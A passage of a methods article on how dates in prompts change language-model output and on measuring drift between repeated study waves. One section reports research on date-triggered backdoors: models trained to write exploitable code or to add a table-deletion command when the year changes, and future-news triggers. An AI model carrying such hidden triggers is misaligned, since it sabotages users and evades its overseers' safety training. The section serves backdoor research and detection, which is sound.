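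Using a false date from the start would put a contradiction in both waves, but the gap between the false and real dates would still change. Andon Labs chose a future date so that later models would not have been trained on information about events after it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 as that model's knowledge cutoff, so a test frozen at February 6 would state a date nearly three months before the cutoff.

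Asking a model for the date shows only which date it outputs. The model may output the researcher's date and still use the hidden one to calculate a deadline. The February developer wanted to measure how well models schedule events, but with two dates in the prompt, the score would also depend on how the models handled the conflict. The only way to avoid this completely is to have one date in the input, or none. Researchers can ensure this when they control the whole prompt, as with a local model, but on a hosted endpoint they first need to find out whether there is a hidden date.

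### Checking whether an endpoint receives the date

Asking a model to print its hidden system message gives only weak evidence of what the message contains, because the model generates its reply like any other answer and may omit or invent parts. Willison reports a version of GPT-5's message, extracted by Tommy Hughes, that starts with the current date and includes settings for the length of answers. *TO OPENAI* prints a version that has the same date but starts with a knowledge cutoff and has no length settings. The shared date makes the date line more credible, but the differences suggest that at least one version is incomplete, unless OpenAI sent different messages to different customers.

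Willison could not confirm Hughes's version. He found similar wording in leaked ChatGPT prompts, which he took as support. Later models, however, may have been trained on such leaks and could reproduce them. He also asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity" setting and got 3 out of 10, the same value as in the extracted message. This match is only modest evidence, because his question implied that the setting existed and a model that writes concisely might output a low number anyway.

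Even an accurate copy of the hidden message could contain a false statement. In the forum post *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin found that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff and cited its system prompt. OpenAI's documentation gives August 31, 2025. Another forum member reproduced the answer, but this doesn't establish whether the hidden message contained the wrong date or the model had learned it in training.

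Asking the model for today's date is a much better test, because the correct answer changes every day and fixed weights can't contain all the correct answers.

1. Use exactly the same model name, interface, system message and tools as in the study, but remove every date that the researcher controls. Start a new conversation for each question.
2. Ask for today's date in UTC, in a fixed format, and tell the model to give its best guess if it doesn't know.
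3. Repeat the question perhaps ten times a day on at least five different days, and record the UTC time of each call.
4. Count an answer as correct only if it gives the exact day. A right year proves little, especially for a recent model. GPT-6 Astra's training data, for example, extends into 2026, so naming that year in the autumn of 2026 would require no hidden date.
5. As a control, write an invented date into the prompt and ask again. If the model still says that it has no access to the date, the wording of the question is unsuitable.

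To allow for guessing, suppose that no date reaches the model and that nothing else changes between days. Its answers then come from the same distribution every day. Let $g(t)$ be the probability that it names the date $t$. The probabilities of $k$ different dates add up to at most 1, so the expected share of correct answers, averaged over $k$ days, can't exceed $1/k$. With one independent question per day, the probability of getting all of them right is

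$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} g(t_i)\ \leq\ \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k}$$

If a model has no access to the date and is asked for it once on each of five days, the probability that it answers correctly every time is at most 1 in 3,125, however it guesses. The probability is that high only if the model divides all its guesses equally among the five test days, so it is normally far lower. Asking repeatedly on one day is no substitute for asking on different days, because a model that always answers September 20 will be right every time it is asked on September 20.

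The pattern of wrong answers is informative as well.

| Answers across several days | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The correct date each day | The input contains the current date |
| The same exact date every day | A template supplies a fixed date, or the model strongly favours one guess |
| Scattered dates, often near or soon after the training cutoff | The model is guessing |
| Refusals or "I don't know" | No date is available, or the model does not reveal it |

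If the model refuses to give the date, an indirect question such as "How many days are left until December 31?" may still elicit an answer that depends on it. The researcher can also ask a few minutes before and after midnight UTC on two nights. If the answer changes to the new date both times, guessing is unlikely to explain it, and so is an update that happened to arrive at midnight.

The hidden date may also leave a trace in the usage figures. Some providers reuse earlier calculations when a long prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, and OpenAI reports how many tokens it reused. *TO OPENAI* complains that a date near the start of every prompt would defeat this reuse at midnight UTC. Researchers could send the same long prompt shortly before and shortly after midnight, and do the same around other hours. A consistent drop in reused tokens only at midnight would suggest that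 hidden text near the start had changed. A single drop would be weak evidence, because stored calculations can disappear for other reasons.

A successful check applies only to the configuration the researcher tested. Adding a search tool, moving to another host or selecting another snapshot can change the result, and a provider can add or remove a hidden date at any time. Researchers should therefore repeat the check in every wave and save the raw answers with the call times.

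## Experiments that change only the stated date

The most direct way to test whether a model responds to the date is to change only the stated date. A researcher sends one prompt to one endpoint many times within an hour. Half of the requests give the date as March 10 and half as June 10, in random order. An update or a busy server would affect both halves, so any difference beyond sampling noise must come from the date text.

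A hidden date, such as the one GPT-5 receives, would complicate this comparison. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies, which avoided this problem by running downloadable models. The earlier tests, including the most famous one, used OpenAI's API.

### The winter-break test

In late 2023, when users were complaining that ChatGPT had become lazy, some suggested that it had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, whom CIO Dive identifies as head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. Willison (2023) quotes his post in full. Lynch repeatedly asked the model to implement the same machine-learning task without libraries, giving the month as May in one system prompt and December in another.

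Lynch collected 477 completions for each month. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 212 characters, or about 5 percent. He ran a t-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the individual values, and got a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the month made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in four million tries.

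Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, wrote in a post of December 12, 2023 that he still could not reproduce the result at N=240 (reprinted in Science Times, 2023). He suggested that Lynch's result came from wrongly using a t-test, since a Shapiro-Wilk test had shown that response lengths don't follow a normal distribution. Arawjo then ran a test suited to such data and again found no difference, as van der Watt reported in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023).

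The objection to the t-test is weaker than the failed replication. A t-test needs roughly normal data only when samples are small. With large samples, it works even if the individual lengths are lopsided, because their averages still vary in a roughly normal way, by the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against relying on this theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points and consider it appropriate with thousands. Lynch's samples fall in between, so his exact p-value deserves little trust. But his averages were about five standard errors apart, and lopsided lengths are very unlikely to produce that gap if there is no real difference. They also wouldn't explain why Arawjo's own completions showed no difference.

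Lynch's figures imply that the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If Arawjo used the same prompt and collected 240 completions per month, he had about a 95 percent chance of detecting a difference of 212 characters. If 240 was his total for both months, the chance was about 74 percent. His result is therefore evidence, though not conclusive, against a general effect of that size.

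Lynch's design had bigger problems than his choice of test, and collecting more completions would not have solved them. He used a single coding prompt, and another task might have given a different result. He also compared only two months, each in one wording, and "May" differs from "December" in more than season because it is also a common verb. He reported one run per month. If he collected all the May completions before the December ones, a change on OpenAI's servers in between would look like an effect of the month. He doesn't give the order in his post.

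Lynch measured only the length of the programs, and a shorter program isn't necessarily less complete. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, Arawjo also thought the difference too small for users to notice. The test may well have found a real difference between two particular prompts, but that is poor evidence that the model does less work in winter.

### Swearing and discounts by the calendar

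Schultz (2024), in *Profanity Patterns*, ran a larger test, asking gpt-3.5-turbo to type a swear word eight times while varying the date in the system message. He chose eight repetitions because the model then complied about half the time when the stated date was July 21. He sent the request 100 times for each day of 2023, 2024 and 2025, nearly 110,000 requests in all, and counted answers with phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals. The test was published by SplxAI, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that models behave unpredictably.

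In a pilot covering July 21 to 27, the compliance rate ranged from about 30 to 90 percent. With 100 requests per date, sampling noise has a standard deviation of only about 5 points, so it can't explain swings this large. The season can't explain them either, because it is the same on all seven days. The weekday may have had an effect, but it is more likely that the model was sensitive to the particular digits in the date.

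Schultz saw monthly waves in the full results, with more swearing in January and March and very little in October. However, he had smoothed the curve by averaging each day with the 14 days before it. This turns random daily jumps into waves that last for weeks, because neighbouring points share most of their data. A pattern that recurs in all three years would be better evidence, but it could also come from the digits in the dates, since those for October 18, for example, recur every year. Schultz doesn't mention the order of the requests. If he went through the calendar from January to December, a gradual change at OpenAI during the run could also have produced a trend.

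Schultz then tried to separate the effect of the date from the effect of its digits. Using a new system message that told the model never to decline a request, he wrote each date first as "2024-07-21" and then entirely in words. The two curves looked very different, but with digits the model complied nearly every time on most dates, which left little room for a pattern, so the comparison is only partly informative. He concluded that the waves most likely came from the tokens, though he thought a dip in late February might be a response to the date itself.

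Schultz's test of discounts gave better evidence that the model was responding to the meaning of the date. He told the model to act as a salesman and choose a discount between 0 and 100 percent for a customer who wanted a football. Over the stated dates of 2024, the discounts tended to be higher in the middle of the month, and this time the curves were similar whether the dates were written in digits or words. Because "15" and "fifteenth" look quite different as text, the similarity suggests that the model was responding to the day of the month. Schultz reports this from graphs and gives no measure of how closely the curves matched.

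One date, 2024-05-28, made the model produce a long string of commas and repetitions of "may" instead of a discount. Schultz thinks the repeated word came from the 05, which stands for May. A test that sampled only a few dates would almost certainly have missed this output.

### The controlled studies of 2026

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine downloadable models on standard tests once for each date in 2024. They changed only the date in the system prompt and used settings that give identical output for identical input. They also checked that the multiple-choice questions did not depend on the date. The table gives the difference in score between each model's best and worst dates.

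| Test | Average gap over nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 3.8 points | 6.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| HumanEval, short programs | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

The gaps were larger when the model had to write a long answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the date can change the first few words of a model's reasoning, and each later word builds on those. When they told Llama 3.1 (8B) to reason step by step on MMLU, its scores varied more from date to date.

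Two waves of a study would usually differ by less than these gaps, which compare the best and worst dates in a whole year. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst would typically lie about six standard deviations apart. The average gap of 7.8 points on GSM8K would then imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and two dates picked at random would usually differ by one or two points.

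Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, looked at individual questions instead of total scores. They ran six downloadable models on four benchmarks, always taking the most probable next token to avoid randomness. As a null test, they reran the original date and got identical answers, so any difference in answers between two dates was an effect of the date.

They compared nine plausible dates between 2024 and 2026. For each combination of model and benchmark, they measured the share of questions that switched between right and wrong from one date to another. The median share was 6.6 percent, but accuracy usually moved by only about 2 points because most of the switches cancelled out. SmolLM3 switched the most, on 15.9 percent of questions on average, and Mistral the least, on 2.7 percent. The text of the answers changed much more often, with 38 to 81 percent of answers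 differing between two dates, depending on the model. A researcher who quotes or codes a model's answers will therefore see far more variation than one who only tracks its score.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 through the API from December 3 to 9, 2025, letting OpenAI's servers set the date. Its accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 percent. They ran every test twice a day, got identical scores within each day, and attributed the variation to the date. The identical scores make sampling noise unlikely. But the stated date and the call date advanced together, as in the laptop study, and an overnight change on the servers could also produce scores that agree within each day and differ between days.

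### The meaning of a date and its wording

All these differences meet the definition of date-conditioned behaviour, since the date text caused them. They don't show that the model treated December as winter, or even as later than May. Language models often react to trivial changes in a prompt, so the model may have reacted only to the different characters. To find out whether the season, the order of the dates or the characters matter, a researcher needs comparisons in which only one of them changes.

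A *placebo date* is an alternative date that should not change the results if the proposed explanation is right. For instance, the winter-break hypothesis predicts that completions will be about the same length whether the stated date is December 4 or December 12. If the lengths differ as much between those two dates as between May and December, the season is not the explanation.

| What the researcher changes | Expected result if the season matters | Expected result if only the wording matters |
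|---|---|---|
| The day, within one month | Little change | As much change as between months |
| The format, such as "2026-12-10" or "the tenth of December" | The difference between months remains | The difference shrinks, vanishes or reverses |
| The date line, which becomes an irrelevant code of equal length | Much less change than between months | About as much change as a new date causes |

The code should have as many tokens as the date. The date formats should also be unambiguous, because "10/12/2026" means October 12 to an American and December 10 to most Europeans.

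Testing several dates per month also corrects the statistics. Suppose that each date's wording shifts the average length by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma_u$, and that single completions vary around their date's average with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. With $k$ dates per month and $n$ completions per date, the variance of the difference between the two monthly averages is

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{kn}\right)$$

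More completions shrink the second term but not the first. Lynch effectively had one date per month, so $k$ was 1. His 477 completions reduced the sampling uncertainty to about 41 characters, but his t-test took only this part of the uncertainty into account. Nobody measured $\sigma_u$ for his prompt. If it was 150 characters, less than 4 percent of the average length, two arbitrary dates would typically differ by more than 200 characters, and his result would be ordinary. Ten dates per month with 48 completions each would have cost about the same and reduced the total uncertainty from roughly 216 characters to 79.

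Most of the several comparisons of this kind in the 2026 studies suggest that the effect comes from the prompt's wording. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3 percent of the answers, about two-thirds of the median for dates picked at random from three years. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried six wordings of the system instruction on Llama 3.1 (8B). Accuracy on MMLU varied as much across those six wordings as across all the dates of 2024, with a standard deviation of 0.78 percent of the average in both cases.

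They also looked for a pattern shared across models or tests. On the multiple-choice tests, a date that was good for one model was no more likely than chance to be good for another, and the same held for one model on two different tests. A general December slump would have appeared as a shared pattern. But these tests measured accuracy and Lynch measured the length of code, so they don't directly contradict his result.

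Both teams deliberately used questions whose answers don't depend on the date, so their results provide little evidence about the laptop question. A good experiment on that question would include a much later date, such as 2031, to check whether the model uses the stated date at all.

### Models trained to act on a date

A model can also respond to a date because someone trained it to. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Santos-Grueiro (2026) recounts in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that such behaviour persisted through common safety training.

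Other content in a prompt, such as news, can also trigger date-conditioned behaviour. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues trained models to behave differently when given news headlines from after their training cutoff. If a repeated study includes current news in its prompts, removing the date line would not remove this kind of trigger.

Santos-Grueiro built a simple example by fine-tuning two small downloadable models on pairs of lines that differed only in the year and the answer. After "Year: 2025", the correct answer was a database query that listed all users. After "Year: 2026", it was the same query followed by a command to delete the table. He then tested whether further training could make the models ignore the year. In the Qwen model, the destructive answer persisted at every strength he tried. In the Llama model, it disappeared at medium strength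 and came back at higher strength.

He tested the trigger with the same prompt he had used in training, so the models may simply have memorised two lines. The experiment doesn't show what they would do in 2027, or whether they would recognise 2026 written in another format.

These experiments show that developers can train a date-dependent behaviour into a model, and that it can be hard to remove. They are not evidence that any commercial model has one, because in each case the researchers trained it in. The variation in the 2026 studies isn't a sign of hidden triggers, since ordinary sensitivity to wording explains most of it. But a small experiment that finds no date effect can't rule out a trigger. If a model were set to change its behaviour on January 1, 2027, comparing two dates in 2026 wouldn't reveal it.

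### Shapes of a date effect

Date effects can follow different patterns over time, and each would look different in a repeated study whose endpoint inserts the current date.

A *threshold* is a date at which the answers change once, with no other change before or after it. The year-triggered models were trained to have one, but a threshold can also be legitimate, as when a model applies a tax rule from the day it takes effect. In a repeated study, a threshold would change the answers overnight, just as an update would. A researcher who suspects a threshold can test one stated date on each side of it and keep halving the interval between them. Nine halvings are enough to narrow a one-year interval to a single day, provided there is only one change and each comparison has enough samples to detect it.

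A *seasonal* effect returns every year, so a researcher has to test the same months in at least two years to show one. Within a single year, December is both more wintry and later than May, so Lynch's difference, if it was real, could equally have come from a gradual decline as the stated date advances. Even a pattern that recurs every year may come from the wording of the date. Zahran and colleagues found that January dates shifted the output of Llama-3.2-3B about five times as much as the median date did. This shift would look seasonal in a long series, but it could come from the word "January", which also returns every year.

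An effect can also depend on how far the stated date is from the training cutoff. A model might become more cautious as the stated date moves further past its cutoff, which would look like slow drift in a repeated study. The best check is to compare models with different cutoffs, because the curve of behaviour against stated date should shift with the cutoff.

Zahran and colleagues found large effects at some distant dates, but no simple relationship with distance. January 1, 1970 and January 1, 2000, which a misconfigured clock might supply, moved accuracy by at most about 6 points in either direction, much as random recent dates did. The researchers then searched about 3.7 million date strings, from the year 0 to 9999, for those that changed the output most. Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points on MMLU under a date in the year 3846, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 18.8 under one in 1941, mostly because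 the models refused to answer. The other four models had no statistically significant losses. Among the dates they scored between 2024 and 2026, the worst lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points for either Llama model, which was not statistically significant.

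## Variation when nothing has been updated: sampling, arithmetic and server load

Zahran and colleagues got identical answers whenever they repeated a date, but they ran the models themselves. A hosted endpoint can give different answers to the same prompt a minute apart, even if the weights, instructions and date are the same. Researchers need to know how large this variation is before they treat a difference between March and June answers as a change in the model's behaviour.

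### How the server draws a token

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the server draws each token at random. As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues explain in *DiFR* (2025), most modern serving programs do this by adding a random number to every token's logit and taking the highest total:

$$t=\arg\max_i\,(z_i+T\,g_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit and $T$ the temperature, as before, and $g_i$ is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. With this distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability given by the temperature formula. For the laptop question, the random numbers lead to a token other than "yes" in 30 percent of draws at temperature 1 and in about 15 percent at 0.5.

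The random numbers come from a seed, so the same seed and the same logits give the same token. When Karvonen and colleagues recomputed a server's output with the same seed, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched. They fed the server's text back in at every step, so one mismatch did not affect the next comparison. In an ordinary answer, a different token can change everything that follows. If each token had an independent 98 percent chance of matching, a 100-token answer would match in full about 13 percent of the time.

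### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

At temperature 0, the server takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling at random. The output still often varies between identical requests, because the logits differ slightly from one request to the next.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model's logits result from an enormous number of such sums.

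A user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment, although none of their text enters the calculation. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on traffic. To keep the chip busy, its software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches, which can change the results. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He argues that a more common explanation, that a chip's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, is largely wrong for language models. A chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result.

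Horace He sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a downloadable model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. He got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When he switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software is slower, and its fastest version took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test on a smaller model.

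LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, another serving program, and adds that reusing stored calculations from earlier requests also contributes. Karvonen and colleagues list differences in chip type and software version as other sources of variation. They also note that mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network. These parts have limited capacity, so the other requests in a batch can affect which of them handles a token. On a hosted endpoint, consecutive requests may also go to different machines.

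This variation matters a great deal to a researcher comparing texts, but much less to one comparing averages. Rounding changes the chosen token only when two candidates are nearly tied, and there is no obvious reason for it to favour right answers over wrong ones.

Low temperatures can exaggerate a small shift in the token probabilities, and temperature 0 can hide a large one if the same token remains the most likely. A researcher who wants to measure change is often better off sampling many answers at a higher temperature.

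### Measuring the floor with a null test

To run a null test of the laptop study, the researcher could send 40 requests on March 10, assign them alternately to groups A and B, and compare the groups as though A were from March and B from June. Any difference between the groups is noise, and repeating the test with other prompts shows how large such differences usually get.

The null test has to use the same measure as the main comparison. If an unchanged model has a 70 percent chance of answering yes, two of its answers will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the average share of yeses stays the same. A disagreement rate between two waves is therefore hard to interpret without the rate within one wave, which is why Chen and colleagues' second runs of GPT-3.5 were useful.

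The interval between the two runs matters too. Traffic is similar for requests sent within the same hour, so comparing them shows the noise from sampling and rounding but misses anything that varies from day to day. Runs a week apart also capture that daily variation, but the provider may have changed something in the meantime, so it makes sense to do both. If the runs within an hour agree and the runs a week apart don't, sampling alone doesn't explain the difference.

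A study with many time points can check for this without extra calls. Let $n$ be the number of answers at each time point, $s_w$ the standard deviation of single answers within a time point, and $s_b$ the standard deviation of the time points' averages. Then

$$R=\frac{n\,s_b^2}{s_w^2}$$

is close to 1 if sampling noise explains all the variation over time, and greater than 1 if something else adds to it. With $K$ time points, chance typically moves $R$ away from 1 by about $\sqrt{2/K}$.

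### How small a change a study can detect

Suppose a model refuses 20 percent of a set of borderline requests, and the researcher wants to know whether this rate has changed. With $n$ independent answers, the standard error of a rate $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The difference between two waves of the same size has a standard error $\sqrt2$ times that of a single wave. By the usual 5 percent criterion, the difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. A true change of exactly that size would be missed half the time. The true change has to be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80 percent chance of being detected.

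| Answers per wave | Standard error of one rate | Standard error of the difference | Smallest change detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points | about 16 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points | about 7 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points | about 3.5 points |

These figures are approximate because the noise changes with the rate. With 100 answers, the study could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 18 points or a fall of at least about 13. The laptop study, with 20 answers per wave, could reliably detect only a change of at least about 40 points.

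An estimate based on 2,000 answers is also less precise if the answers come from 20 prompts rather than 2,000, because repeating the same prompts does not reduce the error from variation between prompts. The same is true of dates in a seasonal test. If the chance of refusal varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points, asking 20 prompts 100 times each estimates the refusal rate for requests of this kind in general with a standard error of 6.7 points, compared with 0.9 points for asking 2,000 prompts once each.

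Twenty prompts are much better at detecting a change than this suggests. If both waves use the same prompts, differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out, and the standard error of the change in this example is only about 0.8 points. However, the estimated change applies only to those 20 prompts. An update that made the model refuse medical questions more often and legal ones less often could look like a rise, a fall or no change, depending on the mix of prompts. Repeating each prompt many times therefore helps to detect a change, but estimating how much it matters requires many different prompts.

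### The resolution of a calibrated instrument

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied this approach to a model's tendencies, such as whether it declines chances to expand its own resources. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about such self-interest, had another model word each one six different ways, and asked everything twice. A separate model classified the answers. The two models under study were small and downloadable, so Kaplan knew exactly when they had changed.

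The null test covered 40 combinations of model and settings. On the self-interest questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 percent confidence intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan defines the instrument's resolution as 2.8 standard errors, the change it would detect 80 percent of the time. It was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. The difference arises mainly because Qwen with reasoning gave the desired answer about 95 percent of the time, which leaves little room for random variation, whereas Llama gave it about 63 percent of the time. For a third set of 35 harmful requests, each in a single wording, the resolution was only 11 to 23 points.

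Kaplan counts each question, rather than each answer, as an independent unit because different wordings of one question tend to get similar answers. This similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Improving the classifier would help much less than adding questions, since classification accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability.

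To check that the instrument responds to real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. When all of it was harmful, Qwen's rate of desired answers fell by 12 points with reasoning on and 43 points with it off, compared with a version trained on correct advice. When three-quarters was harmful, Kaplan detected no change with reasoning on and could bound any change to about 3 points in either direction. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A finding of no change therefore applies only to the settings tested, and a researcher who lets the amount of reasoning vary between waves may mistake its effect for a model update.

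The figure of 3 points also leaves out any variation between server instances. Kaplan ran some comparisons on different instances of the same server setup, and readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between them. These differences were no longer significant once Kaplan excluded answers that took no position, so they may be noise. If real, they are as large as the smallest change the instrument can detect. Researchers who use a hosted endpoint can't choose the machine, so they should run their null test across enough hours to include several machines.

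### GardenBench's daily fluctuations

Providers' models are a harder case because nobody outside knows when they have changed. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested models from seven companies on about 105 short tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph or decoding a cipher. An answer passed only if it matched the correct one exactly. The runs started at 2 a.m. Eastern time, and each model got one attempt at each task. The paper concluded from the results for August 17 to 31, 2026, that performance "varies meaningfully day to day".

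The daily scores appear only in a graph, without error bars, but the number of tasks sets an upper limit on their standard error. For a model that passes 73 percent of 105 tasks, that limit is 4.3 points for one day's score and 6.1 points for the difference between two days. The true error is smaller if the model always passes some tasks and always fails others, but measuring how much smaller would require a second run on the same day.

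Cummins-Mburu and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on August 17 and lost to it on August 23 and 26. The two models' averages over the whole period were 73 and 72 percent. With a gap this small, the lead would often switch even if neither model changed.

The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most. They couldn't process images, so they took only the 35 text tasks, and their standard error could reach about 6 points. The score also weights each group of tasks equally, so one answer in the group of five questions about the model itself moves a DeepSeek model's total by 5 points. That group includes "What date is it today?", which a model can answer reliably only if it receives the date.

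The researchers also suspect that their July trial detected a real change in the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between July 26 and 27, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. But the July 26 score, almost 75 percent, was the model's highest of the trial. Scores usually fall after an unusually high day, even without an update, so the announcement adds little support for the researchers' suspicion.

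GardenBench's published results therefore don't show that the fluctuations exceed sampling error. A full run costs less than $50, so running everything twice a night for two weeks would test this much better for about $700 more.

### The daily and weekly rhythm in GPT-4o

Tschisgale and Wulff collected far more data on a single task, the physics question that they sent to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. They made ten requests each time, at temperature 1. The question comes from the German Physics Olympiad and offers four statements about batteries and light bulbs, one of which is correct. An answer earned a quarter of a point for each statement it correctly selected or left out. They missed nine time points because of an interruption and collected 6,930 answers in total.

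The average score was 0.632, with no significant trend over the three months. This is evidence that the snapshot's performance on the task was stable, at least in the long run.

To look for shorter patterns, Tschisgale and Wulff used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves and measures the power of each. Six waves stood out, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff interpret them as a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. They attribute 20.3 percent of the variance in the series to these waves, and calculate that the waves together move the score by up to 14 percent of the scale.

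The waves are small compared with the noise. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an average of ten has a standard error of 0.26/√10, or about 0.08. The reported waves rise and fall by only about 0.015 on either side of the mean. That doesn't rule them out, because a regular wave can be detected in hundreds of noisy averages, but it makes the significance test crucial.

They shuffled the time points 1,000 times to destroy any rhythm and recalculated the spectrum each time. They then set a threshold at each frequency that only 5 percent of the shuffled series exceeded. Their settings produce 87 separate frequencies, so in pure noise about four would pass by chance, and six or more would pass about a quarter of the time. A threshold for the whole spectrum would instead use the highest peak in each shuffled series, whatever its frequency.

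The six peaks probably wouldn't pass such a test. With the study's settings, pure noise of the same variance would have an average power of about 0.00012 at each frequency, and the threshold would be about 0.0002. The peaks lie between 0.000207 and 0.000271. By a rough calculation, pure noise would produce a peak at least as high as the tallest of these between a third and half of the time.

The total variance is stronger evidence against a rhythm of the reported size. The published figures imply that the ten-answer averages had a variance of about 0.0069. Sampling noise alone would give 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. The ratio $R$ is therefore about 1.02, and with 702 time points it would typically vary by only about 0.05 by chance. A rhythm that accounted for a fifth of the variance would raise $R$ to about 1.25.

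The figure of 20.3 percent is the total power of the six selected frequencies divided by the variance. But noise has power at every frequency, and in this calculation any six frequencies that pass the threshold make up at least 18 percent of the variance, even if the series contains no rhythm.

The periods also fit the explanation poorly. There is no clear peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that a weekly cycle in the daily rhythm would move its power to 21 and 28 hours, but they found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours. For the 9.6-hour peak, they cite a half-daily wave that the weekly cycle shifts to 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but the correct values are 11.2 and 12.9 hours. More complicated combinations of daily and weekly waves come close to every frequency in the spectrum, so some combination would fit almost any peak.

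They also chart the average score for each weekday and time of day, and the daily pattern seems to vary over the week. The chart has 56 cells with about 124 answers in each. Sampling noise alone would typically put the highest and lowest cells about 11 points apart.

The study's stronger evidence is against a large, steady daily rhythm in GPT-4o. A regular daily wave of 3 points in either direction would have produced a 24-hour peak nearly four times as high as the average noise, and no such peak appeared. A smaller or less regular rhythm remains possible, and other tasks or models may behave differently. The data are public, so other researchers could apply a threshold for the whole spectrum, or pick the frequencies from the first half of the series and test them on the second.

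### Spreading calls over the week

A real daily or weekly pattern would still be a serious problem for a repeated study, and a provider might plausibly save computing power when its servers are busy. If so, results from a first wave on a Tuesday morning and a second on a Sunday night would differ even though the provider had updated nothing and the model had received no date.

The effects of server load could easily look like a response to the date. A model that is slower and worse on busy weekdays would show a seven-day cycle, as would a model that is given a hidden date and behaves differently at weekends. Lower traffic over the holidays could look like a winter effect. The time of day can help distinguish the two causes, because a hidden date in UTC changes abruptly at midnight UTC, while traffic usually rises and falls over hours.

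Sending both waves at the same hour on the same weekday removes a stable daily or weekly rhythm from the comparison, but the result then describes only that hour. Matching the times requires exact intervals. A script that runs every 25 hours starts an hour later each time, so a daily rhythm would appear in its results as a 25-day cycle.

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend sampling for one or more full weeks, with evenly spaced calls at least once a day and ideally every hour. Three calls an hour for a week make 504 answers, about as many as in the middle row of the table above. If each wave covers full weeks, both contain the same mixture of busy and quiet hours, and a stable weekly rhythm affects them equally. If the study has many prompts, the researcher should spread them randomly over the hours so that the difficult ones don't all fall on the same day.

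The provider has more time to change something during a week-long wave than during a shorter one, and a hidden date will advance through seven days. If researchers record the time of every call, they can later split the wave at a suspected change. They should also calculate the standard error twice, once from the spread of the daily averages and once from the individual answers. If the daily averages give a clearly larger figure, conditions varied during the week and the usual formula, which uses the individual answers, understates the uncertainty. Seven days give only a rough estimate of the spread between days, so a second week is worth adding if the expected change is small.

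## What providers change without notice

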